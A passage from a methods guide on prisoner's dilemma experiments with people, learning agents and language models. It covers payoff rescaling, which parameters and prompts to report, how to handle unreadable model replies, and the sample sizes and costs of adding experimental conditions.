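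Rescaled copies are most important in studies of language models, because the models' cooperation changed so much in the ten-scale test. At least one copy should have payoffs below 1, where the changes were largest. Han and colleagues recommend that studies of language models in games routinely report sensitivity to scale. They also suggest adding a version that ranks the outcomes in words, without numbers. Researchers should report results for each model separately, since opposite responses can cancel out in an average.

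### What to report

Other researchers can compare a result with their own, or repeat the study, if the report includes:

- all four payoffs, labelled T, R, P and S, and whether players should maximise or minimise them;
- g and l;
- δ, or the number of rounds, and what players knew about the ending;
- the rule by which players change their behaviour, including any learning rate, exploration, noise and order of updating;
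- starting values, such as initial Q-values or the initial share of cooperators;
- for people, the money per point, any show-up fee and the number of games each person played;
- for language models, the full prompt and the treatment of unreadable replies.

Listing g and l as well as the payoffs lets readers catch misprints. For example, the mismatches between payoffs and K in Feehan and Fatima's table were found because the table gives both.

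How researchers handle unreadable replies can affect the cooperation rate. Han and colleagues asked a model again up to twice, then recorded a defection if the reply was still unreadable. They required such cases to make up no more than 2 per cent of decisions in each run. Without such a limit, payoffs that merely confused a model could appear to make it less cooperative.

Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey has a good table to imitate, which lists δ, g, l and the numbers of sessions, participants and matches for each of 32 treatments. A report on the worked design could describe the middle condition in one line: "T, R, P, S = 22, 15, 5, 0 points; g = 0.7, l = 0.5; δ = 0.5, known to players; 15 matches with changing partners."

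Researchers should report early and late matches separately, because a single average can hide changes with experience. In the earlier studies that Embrey and colleagues re-analysed, average cooperation rose with experience in games of more than eight rounds and fell in shorter ones. Researchers should also report how often both players cooperated, so that readers can tell mutual cooperation from taking turns.

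### What the extra conditions cost

Adding a few matrices to a simulation usually takes only more computing time, but adding them to an experiment with people is expensive. Gächter and colleagues calculated that 160 people per game would give them a 95 per cent chance of detecting a difference between cooperation rates of 40 and 60 per cent. By the same method, detecting a difference between 40 and 50 per cent takes about 640 people per game.

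If an experimenter recruits 1,200 people for a one-shot study with three values of T, each game gets 400 people, and the study can reliably detect differences of about 13 percentage points. Adding a rescaled copy of each game cuts each group to 200 people and raises that figure to about 18 points, which is more than the whole effect of temptation in most experiments. Rescaling only the games with the lowest and highest T is a compromise that requires fewer groups. Both copies are needed to show whether scale changes the effect of temptation, because a single copy would show only whether scale changes the level of cooperation.

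Having each person play several games requires fewer people, but brings back the problem of comparison between games. It also takes longer. Gächter and colleagues' eight-game sessions lasted about half an hour, twice as long as the one-game sessions, and 24 per cent of the online workers dropped out.

Moving away from Axelrod's 5-3-1-0 matrix also makes it harder to use earlier results. If the research question allows, the researcher can include that matrix as one condition and vary T around 5 in the others.
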